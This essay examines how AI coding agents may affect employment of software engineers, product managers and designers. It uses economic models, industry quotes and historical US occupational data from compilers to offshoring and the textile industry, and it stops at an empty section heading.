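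The specification for bill-splitting is a good test because it looks precise. An order lapses "after 24 hours", but the text doesn't give the starting point, which could be when the customer places the order or when the last friend gets the link. "Two to six people" may or may not include the customer. The shop charges nobody until everyone has entered a card, but the text doesn't cover what happens if the third of five charges then fails. A program does something definite in each of these cases, but a reader may not notice that the English paragraph leaves them open.

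Haldar argues in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* that Dijkstra's objection doesn't apply to today's tools, and there is a good case for that. Dijkstra imagined ordinary language as the only way into and out of the machine. He also suspected that such machines would be as difficult to build as to use, and guessed that it might take a few thousand years to get from ordinary language to a usable formal system. A coding agent takes English and produces formal code, which people can run, test and correct, and it can ask questions before it starts. Someone still has to notice and fill the gaps in the specification.

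dr0l3 takes this to be what engineers were selling all along. Customers never paid for typing. They paid for someone to turn a vague wish into a working system and confirm that it did what they wanted. As agents take over the typing, in dr0l3's words, "the translation is the job".

### More translation, perhaps by fewer people

Even if translation is hard, agents may learn to do it. *The Bottleneck Moved* (2026) recommends that product managers write down the principles behind their specifications, so that a colleague or an agent can work out what to build without calling the product manager. Product managers who do this well will have handed over part of their job. For the shop, one principle might be that nobody should ever lose money because a friend changed their mind, and an agent could derive much of the refund policy from that.

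*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) predicts that AI will draft specifications and people will check that the drafts express what they meant. It cites an experiment in which raters mostly gave AI-written specifications high marks for saving time, but it predicts that people will still supply the intent, knowledge of the field and final judgement.

How far that division protects jobs depends on how easily AI can replace the human part. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives difficulty of replacement as a second condition, alongside elastic demand, for the Jevons paradox to create jobs. Its example gives AI and human labour equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that each is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, output is then 2KL/(K + L), where K is the amount of AI and L the amount of human labour. One unit of each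 produces one unit of output. Ten units of AI with one of labour produce about 1.8, and output stays below 2 however much AI is added, unless labour also increases. With an elasticity above 1, that limit disappears and AI can produce output alone. The demand argument therefore assumes that the elasticity stays below 1 for the work of saying what to build.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might become far more productive and busy, or each case might need less legal work and there might be fewer lawyers.

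Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain how the better outcome could come about. When every task has to go well for the result to be worth anything, a worker freed from one task can do the others better. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, as Imas describes it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the value of the output is the product of the quality of each task, and the quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time spent on it. For example, a person who divides eight hours equally among deciding, designing, coding and checking, at a quality of 2 for each, produces an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does the coding equally well, the person can spend 2⅔ hours on each remaining task, and the output rises to about 38. The output would still rise if the machine were slightly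 less than half as good at coding as the person.

The person in this example is now more valuable and will probably earn more. But output per worker has risen about 2.4 times, so the formula for employment applies with A = 2.4. With an elasticity of 0.5, about a third of the jobs disappear. Imas adds that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk, because automating one or two tasks can eliminate the whole job. A product manager who mostly writes up other people's decisions is more at risk than one who also talks to customers, sets priorities and tests the result.

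Ng's solution to the bottleneck is product managers who understand users well enough to decide by gut, and who use data to improve their instincts. This raises the same difficulty, because a product manager who decides twice as fast can keep twice as many engineers busy. When his team once disagreed about which of four features users would prefer, a survey of about 1,000 users contradicted what he had believed. He advised learning from the survey rather than simply obeying it, so that the next decision could be quick.

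Suppose better instincts and AI drafting together halve the time a product manager at the shop spends on each feature, from 17 hours to about eight. The shop keeps all its engineers and builds 56% more features. It then does more translation than before with 22% fewer product managers. Those who stay may well be paid more. Gans cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that when technology takes the routine tasks out of an occupation, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, and wages can rise while employment falls.

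## The argument that managers, designers and engineers merge into one job

Some people who build coding agents doubt that companies will keep hiring people under the title of product manager. Any count of how many product managers a company needs assumes that it will. These people expect one person to do all the deciding, designing, coding and checking, and many of them call that person a builder.

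### Cherny's prediction

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made the best-known forecast of this kind on a podcast in February 2026. He predicted that by the end of the year "everyone is going to be a product manager ..." (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). He thought the title "software engineer" would start to disappear and that the change would be painful for many people.

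In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from that spring, Cherny says his manager had not coded for 15 years before joining the Claude Code team. She codes now, and so do the team's product manager and designer. Cherny had not written any code by hand in over six months, which left him more time to talk to users and work out what to build.

Few companies resemble that team. Anthropic looks for technical ability even in people it hires for other jobs, according to Versolexis, which published an edited transcript of the February podcast. Cherny also told Platformer that coding is solved only for the fairly simple code he works on, and that models still make mistakes in the large, complicated systems many big customers have. The shop's old checkout, with its buried rule about one payment per order, may be closer to those systems. Even on his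 own team, Cherny said in February, the roles overlapped by only about half. He wrote more of the code, and the product manager did more of the coordinating, planning and forecasting. In its October share filing, Anthropic still measured how much code each engineer contributed.

### The three-way standoff

If an agent lets anyone do all three jobs, people in each job have reason to think they can do without the other two. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls this a "Mexican standoff", after the film scene in which three gunmen each aim at the other two. In *Marc Andreessen* (2026), the transcript of a January podcast interview, he says every engineer, product manager and designer now expects to be able to do the other two jobs. He thinks they are all more or less right, because AI is now good at many of the tasks in each job. He expects all three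 to think next that they can do without their managers.

Managers, designers and engineers are also competing for the same remaining work. In a personal blog post, Justin Jackson discusses advice that engineers should focus on setting goals, understanding users, shaping the experience and designing robust systems. But company leaders think goals belong to them, product managers think they understand users best, and designers want control of the experience, which leaves engineers with system design.

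Andreessen uses the office memo as a precedent. In 1970 a vice president dictated memos to a secretary. When email arrived, secretaries printed out executives' messages and typed the replies. Executives now type their own emails, and their assistants arrange travel and events. Both jobs survived, but their tasks changed. Andreessen doesn't say how many secretaries companies needed afterwards, so the example doesn't show whether the number of jobs fell.

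Andreessen expects the winners to be people who know one field deeply, whether management, design or engineering, and can do the other two well with AI. He tells his ten-year-old son to learn to write code, because someone who can't write it can't judge what the agents produce. Cherny thinks this kind of knowledge will stop mattering in a year or two. If so, almost anybody could become a builder. But if Andreessen is right, a builder first has to become good at one of the old jobs, and a company that stops training people in those jobs will eventually run short of builders.

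### One generalist or four specialists

Companies split work among specialists because each is faster at their own part, but handing work from one to the next takes time. An invented example shows how agents could change this trade-off. Suppose a feature has four parts: deciding what to build, designing, coding and checking. Each part takes a specialist 10 hours, and each of the three hand-offs takes another 6 hours of explaining and correcting, for a total of 58 hours. A generalist has no hand-offs but needs 15 hours for each part, for a total of 60 hours, slightly more than the specialists.

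If agents make everyone a fifth faster, the specialists take 8 hours for each part and the generalist takes 12. The hand-offs still take 6 hours each, because people have to explain things to one another. In total, the specialists need 50 hours and the generalist needs 48.

| | Specialist, hours per part | Hours per hand-off | Four specialists, total | Generalist, hours per part | One generalist, total |
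|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 6 | 58 | 15 | 60 |
| Agents speed up the work | 8 | 6 | 50 | 12 | 48 |
| Agents also shorten hand-offs | 8 | 5 | 47 | 12 | 48 |

The last row reverses the result. If agents also cut each hand-off from 6 hours to 5, the specialists need 47 hours and win again. In general, with s hours per part for a specialist, g for a generalist and h per hand-off, one person wins when

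4(g − s) < 3h

With six-hour hand-offs, the generalist finishes first only if they are less than four and a half hours slower than the specialists on each part. The generalist was five hours slower before agents and four hours slower afterwards. Even with the smaller gap, the specialists finish first if each hand-off takes less than five hours and twenty minutes. They could also finish first if agents help them more than the generalist. For example, if specialists got down to 7 hours a part and the generalist stayed at 12, the specialists would finish first, in 46 hours.

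So the argument for merging depends on agents speeding up the work more than they speed up explaining it to colleagues. They may well speed up both, since an agent can summarise the product manager's decisions for an engineer and answer questions at any hour. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can change which tasks belong to which job without automating any of them, just by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands. By the same logic, the AI system that Dorsey and Botha want for Block would make specialists more useful, since it would keep everyone informed.

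*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar split in a model with specialists and people who coordinate them. When AI gets better at the specialists' tasks but not at coordinating, coordination becomes more valuable relative to expertise, and in one example a firm goes from between four and five specialists to none. When AI gets better at coordinating, some coordinators lose their jobs but no specialists do.

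A broader job has to pay more because the worker needs every skill it involves, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In the middle row of the table, the generalist's two-hour advantage disappears if generalists cost over about 4% more per hour. But when an agent takes over the skilled steps, the remaining work requires less skill, which makes it cheaper both to fill a broad job and to split the work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that theory alone can't settle whether AI makes jobs broader.

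In their model, hand-offs can still disappear when an agent does several steps in a row. A person then checks only the last result, so adding a neighbouring step requires no extra checking, though it raises the chance of failure. If an agent designs and codes the shop's payment page in one run, the designer hands nothing to the engineer, and whoever checks the page has to judge both the design and the code. Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in descriptions of business processes, where the steps that people give to AI are next to one another far more often than they would be by chance. This evidence is about how people use AI and doesn't show whether employers have changed any jobs.

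Merging jobs can also make sense even when it saves no hours. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much is lost by separating its tasks. In a talk summarised by Princeton BCF, the university's finance centre, Garicano gives several reasons why separating tasks can cause losses, including that some results can only be measured jointly. If sales of group gifts don't rise after the launch, it is hard to tell whether the 24-hour rule, the payment page or the code is to blame, but a single builder is responsible for all three.

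There is some evidence that people already take on work from outside their own occupations. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites an OpenAI analysis of work messages in ChatGPT that matched a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5% of those messages, the task belonged to an occupation other than the user's. This figure counts attempts, and a lawyer who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula adds as much to it as a designer who releases a feature.

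The report's Upwork evidence is more directly about hiring. Job postings that involve AI list slightly more tasks on average than other postings, and they more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. But Chin and colleagues count a posting as AI-related if the client wants AI skills or tools, or wants someone to improve AI output, and the largest group of tasks in these postings is building chatbots and machine-learning models. Those projects may be broad because the products are new. Testing also grew as a share of all Upwork postings in the year to the first half of 2026, so many clients still pay someone separately to check the work.

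### Using a tool and knowing a field

Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the Codex desktop app at OpenAI, thinks that replacing product managers with builders is a terrible idea. *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company* (Gothelf, 2026) quotes his objection from a July podcast: "Yes, you can use Excel, but you cannot work on the finance team." He accepts overlap, and roles have collapsed on his own team, according to the interview published by Lenny's Newsletter as *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*, but he calls it a big mistake to eliminate roles entirely. One of his reasons, according to a summary by Summify, is that each discipline has best practices a company can lose. His objection goes against his commercial interest, since he has a product to sell to would-be builders.

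The bill-splitting feature shows what a company might lose by merging the three jobs. An engineer working alone could build a payment page that friends mistake for a scam. A designer might overlook the odd cent when three people split $50. A product manager might not know that the refund code assumes a single payment, and so not think to test an old refund.

The comparison with Excel somewhat understates what coding agents can do, though. Excel adds up a column whether or not the figures belong in it, whereas an agent has learned a great deal about design and engineering. If the builder asked whether strangers would trust the payment page, the agent would probably raise the scam problem. The builder still has to think of asking, and then has to judge the answer. This suggests that merged jobs will work better for familiar features, where a checklist covers most of what can go wrong, than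 for unusual ones.

Cherny could reply by citing Anthropic's recent hackathons, whose winners were mostly not professional engineers and included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. They presumably knew their own trades well, so their wins fit Ambrosino's point about as well as Cherny's. A hackathon entry also doesn't have to keep working for years alongside other people's code.

### Firms that merged the roles first

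Gothelf, a consultant and author who teaches product management, heard about two such companies from two cousins. One cousin is a designer at a company of about 100 people, and the other manages products at a company of about 4,000. Both companies were combining design and product management into one position, as LinkedIn had announced the year before. One company calls people in this position "creators" and the other calls them "builders". Both expect them to take an idea to production, but neither had figured out how this would work in practice.

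The smaller company has ten people in product and design, and the cousin there wasn't too worried. The larger one has 350. A builder doesn't have to hand off work within a feature, but that work can still conflict with other builders' work, as nearly happened between the bill-splitting team and the team replacing the payment system. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and 350 form 61,075. Most pairs will never need to talk, but somebody has to notice the ones that do, and that used to be part of the engineering manager's job.

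The old process also led people to drop many of the weaker ideas, because code review, testing and gradual release made each feature slow and expensive to ship. At one or both of the companies, staff now have an agent investigate whether an idea is worth building. It searches competitors' products, internal data and invented customer profiles, and always finds the idea viable.

Neither company ever removes a feature. At the larger one, a feature that earns $1 million a year costs more than that to support, but nobody wants to propose removing it. This problem is older than coding agents. Gothelf cites a 2019 report by the software company Pendo, which found that customers rarely or never used 80% of the features in an average product. Builders who ship faster will add more of these features unless someone has the job of rejecting them.

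This is second-hand evidence from two relatives, and Gothelf sells training in the discipline that these companies are merging into other jobs. Still, the difficulty is plausible, because a company can announce a new title much faster than it can decide who may release code to millions of customers. Gothelf's first recommendation is to let everyone build prototypes but keep the right to release code separate, with a fixed process that code must go through to reach customers.

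That rule brings back a hand-off. In the middle row of the table, suppose the generalist takes 36 hours to decide, design and code and 6 to hand the work over, and a specialist takes 8 to check it. The total is 50 hours, the same as the four specialists needed.

### One title, fewer people or more

Whether the jobs merge is a poor guide to how many people a company will employ. In the example, agents alone cut the work on a feature from 58 hours to 50, and giving it all to one person saves only two more hours, so most of the pressure to cut staff comes from the agents. With or without the merger, the number of jobs depends on how many more features the company then builds.

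Giving all three jobs one title can make it hard to see whether a company has cut or added jobs. Suppose a company has 70 engineers, 20 product managers and 10 designers, and renames them all builders. A year later it might have 80 builders or 130. In both cases, a count by job title would show 70 fewer engineers, although the company has cut 20 jobs in the first case and added 30 in the second.

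Cherny told Platformer that many companies will need fewer engineers and many others will need far more. Anthropic is in the second group. By February its engineering team had roughly quadrupled in a year, according to the Versolexis transcript, while code changes per engineer had tripled. Few companies can count on demand growing that fast.

He also predicts that in three years there will be 100 times as many people writing code, or using agents to write it, as there are today. That number would include an accountant who builds a dashboard and is still paid to do accounts, so it isn't a forecast of programming jobs. Cherny often compares engineers with the scribes who copied books before printing. Reading and writing later spread to nearly everyone, but most people who could write didn't work as scribes.

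Merging jobs can also leave some people without one. Gans finds that when the tasks in the more expert job are hard to separate, a company can keep that job and eliminate the less expert one whose work was automated. If the shop's product manager becomes a builder and takes on the testing with an agent, the tester may lose their job.

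## What earlier programming tools did to software employment

Companies had reorganized software jobs several times before coding agents existed, usually after a new tool took over part of the work. Since the 1950s, people have expected one tool after another to reduce the need for programmers, or to let managers do without them. Over that time, the number of Americans in computer jobs grew from a few thousand to several million.

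Software employment grew as programming got easier, and people who expect agents to create jobs often cite that growth. It is weaker evidence than they think, because computers were also getting cheaper and government statisticians kept changing the job categories they counted.

### Compilers and COBOL

The earliest programs were lists of instructions for one particular machine, such as fetch this number, add that one, store the result here. In some organisations a programmer planned the calculation and a lower-ranking coder converted the plan into these instructions. A compiler is a program that does the coder's job. A person writes something like "total = price × quantity" in a high-level language, and the compiler converts it into machine instructions.

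IBM promised in its 1954 proposal for Fortran, a language for scientists and engineers, that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. COBOL, the business language that followed around 1960, used English verbs such as ADD and MOVE, partly so that managers could read the programs.

The consultant Roger Clarke reports that, according to commentators, programmers wrote about as many lines a day in languages such as COBOL as they had before. Productivity therefore rose with the number of machine instructions each line replaced. If a programmer writes ten lines a day either way, and each COBOL line replaces five machine instructions, one person does the work of five. Clarke adds that the new languages required less skill.

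The number of computer specialists, mainly programmers and systems analysts, grew more than twentyfold, from about 12,000 in 1960 to 275,000 in 1972, according to *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982), an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If organisations had wanted no more software than before, a fivefold rise in productivity would have eliminated four-fifths of the jobs.

Most of that growth probably came from the spread of computers. The first electronic computer dates from 1946, and there were more than 100,000 by the time *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) surveyed the field for the Bureau. An organisation that bought its first computer needed programmers, whatever language they wrote in. Compilers may have added to the demand by making computers worth buying for more purposes, but these totals don't show how much.

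The totals also don't show what happened to the coders. The Census Bureau first gave computer work its own occupations in 1970 (Beckhusen 2016, *Occupations in Information Technology*), and compilers were standard by then. Some coders presumably learned the new languages and became programmers, but nobody knows how many did not.

### Easier languages and packaged programs

To forecast computer jobs for 1980, Critchlow and colleagues questioned seven computer manufacturers and more than 130 organisations that used computers. Some of the manufacturers' answers resemble those people give today. One described software that could write simpler software, and thought it would hold the number of programmers steady. Another expected more work for system designers and analysts and less for programmers. Researchers were also working on languages simple enough for people outside the computer department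 to bypass programmers.

Packaged programs were a separate threat to programming jobs. Many companies paid their own programmers to write payroll programs that were much like other companies'. If a supplier wrote one good payroll program and sold it to a thousand companies, most of that work would disappear. Critchlow and colleagues expected suppliers to offset part of the loss by hiring a small group of highly skilled programmers, and thought machine operators might eventually do some of the programming that was left. Manufacturers had so far seen little demand for packages because many customers believed their needs were too specialised.

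The forecasters predicted slower growth in programming jobs, from 176,500 in 1970 to 250,000 in 1980. They also expected slower growth in the number of systems analysts, who study business problems and work out how computers should handle them, from about 103,000 to 165,000. They expected the number of keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, to fall from 300,000 to 235,000, because staff such as airline ticket agents would enter data at their own terminals. This is an early version of the argument about the shop owner and the coding agent, because the ticket agent would no longer have to go through someone else to use the computer.

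Employers hired far more programmers and analysts than forecast. Leon counted 341,000 programmers in 1980, 36% above the forecast. Analysts, together with the small category of other computer specialists that Critchlow and colleagues had grouped with them, came to 243,000, 47% above the forecast. The two studies used different surveys, but their starting figures nearly agree, at about 279,000 people in these jobs in 1970 and 273,000 in 1972.

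The forecasters expected slower growth partly because computers had already spread so widely, which they wrote had "greatly reduced the untapped new customer base". According to Beckhusen, sales of personal computers then rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to more than a million in 1980 and nearly 20 million in 1990. The forecasters had done careful work and talked to the right people, but they badly underestimated how much demand for computing would grow.

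Leon attributes much of the growth in jobs to falling computer prices. As better equipment became cheaper, industries that could not previously afford computers began to use them. The 1970s are therefore weak evidence that easier programming creates programming jobs, because cheaper hardware could have produced the same growth without better programming languages.

The consultant James Martin went much further than the Bureau's forecasters in his book *Application Development Without Programmers*, published in the early 1980s. It was about what he called fourth-generation languages. (The earlier generations were machine code, a readable shorthand for it, and languages such as COBOL.) These languages were mostly "nonprocedural", meaning the user describes the result and the software works out the steps. To list every order over $100 in COBOL, a programmer had to write instructions to open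 the file, read each record, test the amount, print the matches and stop at the end. In a fourth-generation language, a manager could get the same list by typing one line.

Martin wrote in his preface that the new languages "promise to change the entire fabric of DP development" (DP, or data processing, was the usual name for a company's computer department). He expected major changes for many people in the department, from its manager to the junior programmers, and thought many programmers would instinctively resist.

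*Fourth Generation Languages Update*, a mid-1980s report by the market research firm INPUT subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called the claims for these languages "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. By the late 1990s companies were moving away from fourth-generation tools, according to ADTmag's *Are 4GLs history*. An analyst at the research company IDC blamed the spread of networked systems and then the internet, which needed a layer of software between the user and the database. The same article reports a shortage of programmers, "Whether it be Cobol, C or Java", almost twenty years after Martin wrote about doing without them.

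Fourth-generation languages survived for reports and database queries, where one line can replace a page of code. That took a task away from programmers. But the number of IT workers in the United States nearly doubled in the 1980s, from 781,000 to 1.5 million. The spread of personal computers could explain all of that growth.

### Kraft's claim that managers were routinising the work

Job counts don't measure the quality of the jobs. The sociologist Philip Kraft examined job quality in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), based on interviews with both groups. He argued that managers were dividing programming into simple pieces so that they could control it and hire lower-paid people, as factory owners had done with older crafts.

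Kraft called structured programming the centrepiece of this effort. Programmers using this method build programs from a few standard patterns, such as "do this, then that" and "repeat until done", instead of letting the program jump to any line. He also objected to ready-made modules, and to teams in which one chief programmer plans and everybody else assists. He described management consultants as hoping to replace most programmers with "nonprogrammers, such as managers or clerks" and a few advanced computer scientists. Christian Klein's plan for SAP, in which data scientists and product managers program in natural language, is similar.

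Edsger Dijkstra harshly criticized Kraft's book in *A book review* (1978). He complained that Kraft gave almost no evidence, and that the article Kraft quoted in support of the consultants' hopes contained no such claim. Kraft had written that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with younger, cheaper ones. Dijkstra replied that no manager he had met would be so foolish, because skilled people were too scarce. In his view, machines had taken over the clerical part of programming, and the rest had become harder because customers now wanted more ambitious software. He conceded that some older programmers without much formal training might struggle to find work, but he thought this was because the job now demanded more skill, not less.

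Dijkstra was not a neutral reviewer, since he was one of the leading advocates of structured programming, and he based his defence of managers on the ones he knew. Still, his explanation has held up better than Kraft's. Almost thirty years later, Robert Glass listed Kraft's errors in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*. Programmers had largely moved on from structured programming to methods that nobody accused of reducing their skills. Software had become more complex, and managers had not made maintenance, the repair and updating of old programs, routine. Kraft had also seen the locked computer room, where only professional operators could touch the machine, as a way of separating thinking from doing, but a generation later programmers had computers on their own desks.

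Kraft was right that the work had tiers. Critchlow and colleagues found that about two-thirds of systems analysts had a bachelor's degree, compared with slightly more than a third of programmers. If managers had succeeded in routinising the work, employment should have grown fastest in the lower tier, which can be checked against the official counts.

### Analysts, programmers and developers in the official counts

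Systems analysts are the closest thing in the old statistics to a separate job of translation. The other two relevant occupations are programmers and software developers, whom earlier statisticians called software engineers. In the official definitions that Beckhusen reproduces, programmers write code from someone else's specifications and may help with the design. Software developers analyse what users need, then design and build the software.

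The table draws on four sources. Leon's figures for 1972 and 1980 come from a monthly government survey of households. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* gives figures for 1990 and 2000 and reassigns the 1990 workers to the 2000 occupation categories. Beckhusen gives each occupation's share of roughly 4.45 million employed IT workers in 2014. Data USA's *Computer programmers (Legacy)* gives a figure for programmers in 2017.

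| Year | Programmers | Software engineers or developers | Systems analysts | Source and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 186,000 | no such category | 74,000 | Leon |
| 1980 | 341,000 | no such category | 201,000 | Leon, comparable with 1972 |
| 1990 | 707,000 | 244,000 | 344,000 | Census Bureau, categories of 2000; analysts include computer scientists |
| 2000 | 663,000 | 719,000 | 694,000 | Census Bureau, comparable with 1990 |
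| 2014 | about 440,000 | 1.1 million | about 540,000 | Beckhusen, categories of 2010; computer scientists and web developers separate |
| 2017 | 429,000 | – | – | Data USA |

In the table, only 1972 with 1980 and 1990 with 2000 are safe to compare. In the 1970s, the number of analysts grew by 172% and the number of programmers by 83%. This contradicts Kraft, because analysts were the better-educated group and their number grew about twice as fast. The data also show no decline in coders, since the number of programmers rose by 155,000.

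The 1990s look more like the optimists' account. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of analysts rose by about 350,000, while the number of programmers fell by 43,000, or 6%. The largest increase was 475,000 in software engineers, whose official description includes both working out what users need and building it. On these figures, translation grew, but much of the growth was in jobs that also involved building the software. That fits the argument that jobs merge at least as well as the argument that translators benefit most.

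Some of this pattern could come from changes in job titles rather than in the work. People describe their own jobs on the census form, and the Bureau assigns each answer to a category. If a company renames its programmers "software engineers", they move to a different category. Combining the two categories avoids this problem. The total rose by 45% in the 1990s, so the number of people who write software did not fall overall. The number of analysts still grew faster, by 102%. A census-based series in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) shows a similar pattern, with a combined group of technicians and programmers falling from 800,000 to 700,000 over the decade.

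Changes in occupational categories can make job growth look larger than it was. *Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation*, a table from the household survey, shows analysts and computer scientists growing from 276,000 in 1983 to 1.81 million in 2001 under the old categories. The 2000 census, which used newer categories, found only 694,000 people in the corresponding group. The surveys differ in other ways too, but most of the gap probably comes from the splitting of old categories. Beckhusen describes how the Census Bureau replaced two detailed IT occupations with eight between 1990 and 2000. The newer system would classify many of the "analysts" of the 1990s as software engineers, database administrators or network specialists.

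The Census Bureau warns in *The Relationship Between the 1990 Census and Census 2000 Industry and Occupation* that most detailed occupations in the 2000 census do not match those of earlier censuses. The household survey switched to the new system in January 2003, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* calls "a complete break in comparability". In *How many programmers are there?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger thinks the change of categories explains at least part of the fall in the number of programmers after 2000.

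The counts also allow a rough check on Drucker's 1988 forecast that large businesses would lose at least two-thirds of their managers within twenty years. The Census Bureau found 136,000 computer and information systems managers in 1990 and 323,000 in 2000, about one for every ten computer specialists in both years. By 2014 there was about one for every seven other IT workers, though the categories had changed again. More than two decades of better programming tools and communication do not seem to have reduced the number of managers relative to software staff. The same check is impossible for product managers, who have no category of their own in these tables, and for software designers, whom the census counts together with people who design clothes and furniture.

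### Offshoring after 2000

After the technology bubble burst in 2000, American programmers worried less about new tools than about cheaper programmers in India and elsewhere. In *Letting the computer boys take over*, Ensmenger treats this as one episode in a much longer argument over who controls technical work.

To the customer, offshoring looks a lot like using a coding agent, although it automates nothing. The customer sends a specification to somebody who knows little about the business and gets back code at a fraction of the local price. If the specification is vague, the code will probably be wrong. This makes offshoring a fairly good test of what happens when the price of coding falls but the work of translating business needs into specifications stays the same.

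Princeton economist Alan Blinder made the best-known forecast about offshoring in 2006 and 2007. He argued that a service can move to a country with lower wages if workers can deliver it electronically with little loss of quality, and he ranked computer programming among the American jobs most open to this. He was rating how easily the work could move, not predicting that all of it would, though many people read the ranking as a prediction.

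The occupation he ranked so high shrank by a third, from 663,000 programmers in 2000 to about 440,000 in 2014. Bessen notes that the title "computer programmer" has been in decline for decades. But the number of software developers rose by nearly 400,000 over the same fourteen years, well over the 220,000 programming jobs lost, so it was bad advice in 2007 to tell a child not to study computing because programming was going abroad.

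Nobody can say how much of the fall offshoring caused. Some of it is relabelling, and the collapse of many internet companies after 2000 eliminated jobs regardless of offshoring. By Beckhusen's figures, the number of American IT workers more than doubled in the 1990s, to 3.4 million, then took fourteen years to grow by another third, to 4.6 million. The common claim that American IT jobs have roughly doubled every decade since the 1970s, repeated by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2016), therefore stopped being true in 2000. Beckhusen attributes the slowdown to the end of the dot-com bubble. Offshoring may also have contributed, and the market may have begun to saturate.

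Using a coding agent is also much less trouble than hiring a firm overseas. A company that sends work abroad has to write a contract, wait overnight for answers and manage people it seldom meets, which is too much effort for a two-day job. An agent returns the code in minutes, and the customer can change the request as often as needed. Agents can therefore take over small, loosely defined tasks that companies never sent abroad.

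### Low-code tools

Website builders and "no-code" or "low-code" tools let people assemble software from ready-made parts, often by dragging them around a screen. The publisher Tim O'Reilly calls the web another "end of programming" because it let anyone put together a simple application. WordPress let non-programmers create websites, and services such as Stripe handled card payments with very little code, so a small shop could open online without the programmer it would once have needed.

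O'Reilly thinks this led to more programming work because successful sites became increasingly complicated. For example, a ready-made payment service that handles one card per order is enough for most shops at first. If a shop grows and wants to let friends split a bill, it has to pay somebody to write that feature.

Judging by Beckhusen's shares, the United States still had about 190,000 web developers in 2014, although anyone could build a simple site without one. The Census Bureau began counting them separately only in 2010, so it is hard to tell how many there would have been without WordPress. Software jobs of all kinds were growing during these years and, as with personal computers, more people and businesses were going online.

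In Haacked's *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009), the programmer Phil Haack described the weakness of such tools. If a company gives a business manager a drag-and-drop system and asks for an application, the manager doesn't have to write syntax but still has to decide what happens in every case, because the computer tolerates no vagueness. Haack writes that the company hasn't got rid of its programmers: "you've just converted a business type into a programmer". He thinks such a person has the advantage of knowing the business very well, and he points out that most of the work in building an application is not coding.

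### What happened to textile workers

Software markets have grown for nearly all of the industry's short history. Bessen uses cotton cloth as an example of an industry that went from rapid growth to decline.

The power loom reached American mills in 1814. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving imports aside, making a hundred times as much cloth with a thirtieth of the labour per yard takes about 3.3 times as much labour. Mill employment grew for more than a century while machines took over most of the work in each yard.

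People bought so much more cloth because they had so little to begin with. Bessen explains in *Automation and jobs* that in the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothing. Cloth was expensive, and families made much of it at home, which was very slow. As it got cheaper, they bought a second set of clothes, then more, then curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets. The machines kept improving at much the same rate, but cloth purchases barely grew.

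The effect on jobs changed as the elasticity of demand fell. At Bessen's 1810 elasticity of 2.13, halving the price makes people buy more than four times as much, so employment more than doubles. At his 1995 elasticity of 0.02, halving the price raises purchases by about 1%, so employment falls by almost half. American broad-fabric mills employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the later losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Steel and cars followed the same pattern, with elasticity falling from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

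In Bessen's model, people buy a product for every use worth more than its price, so better tools can first raise and then reduce employment in the same industry. Suppose a software shop can think of 100 features, with values spread evenly between zero and $20,000, and its engineers cost $150 an hour. If each feature takes 100 hours, it costs $15,000, and the 25 features worth more than that require 2,500 hours of work. If better tools cut the cost to $10,000, the shop builds 50 features at 67 hours each and needs about 3,300 hours. At $5,000 it builds 75 features at 33 hours each and needs 2,500 hours again. At $1,000 it builds 95 features and needs only about 630 hours.

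So the first round of improvements creates work and the later ones destroy it, although the tools get steadily better throughout and the shop builds more each time. For values spread evenly up to a maximum of b, Bessen's formula for the elasticity at price p is

ε = p / (b − p)

The elasticity of demand is 3 at a price of $15,000, 1 at $10,000 and a third at $5,000. Employment peaks where the elasticity passes through 1, which here is $10,000, or half of the highest value. Bessen proves that several other common distributions also give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

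Bessen also concludes that faster progress does not in itself make job losses more likely. It speeds up whatever is already happening, so an industry with unmet demand adds jobs more quickly. By the same reasoning, an industry with falling prices sooner reaches the point where employment peaks and begins to decline. If agents cut the cost of software tenfold in a few years, programmers could see employment in their field rise and then fall within a single career.

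### How far the cotton comparison goes

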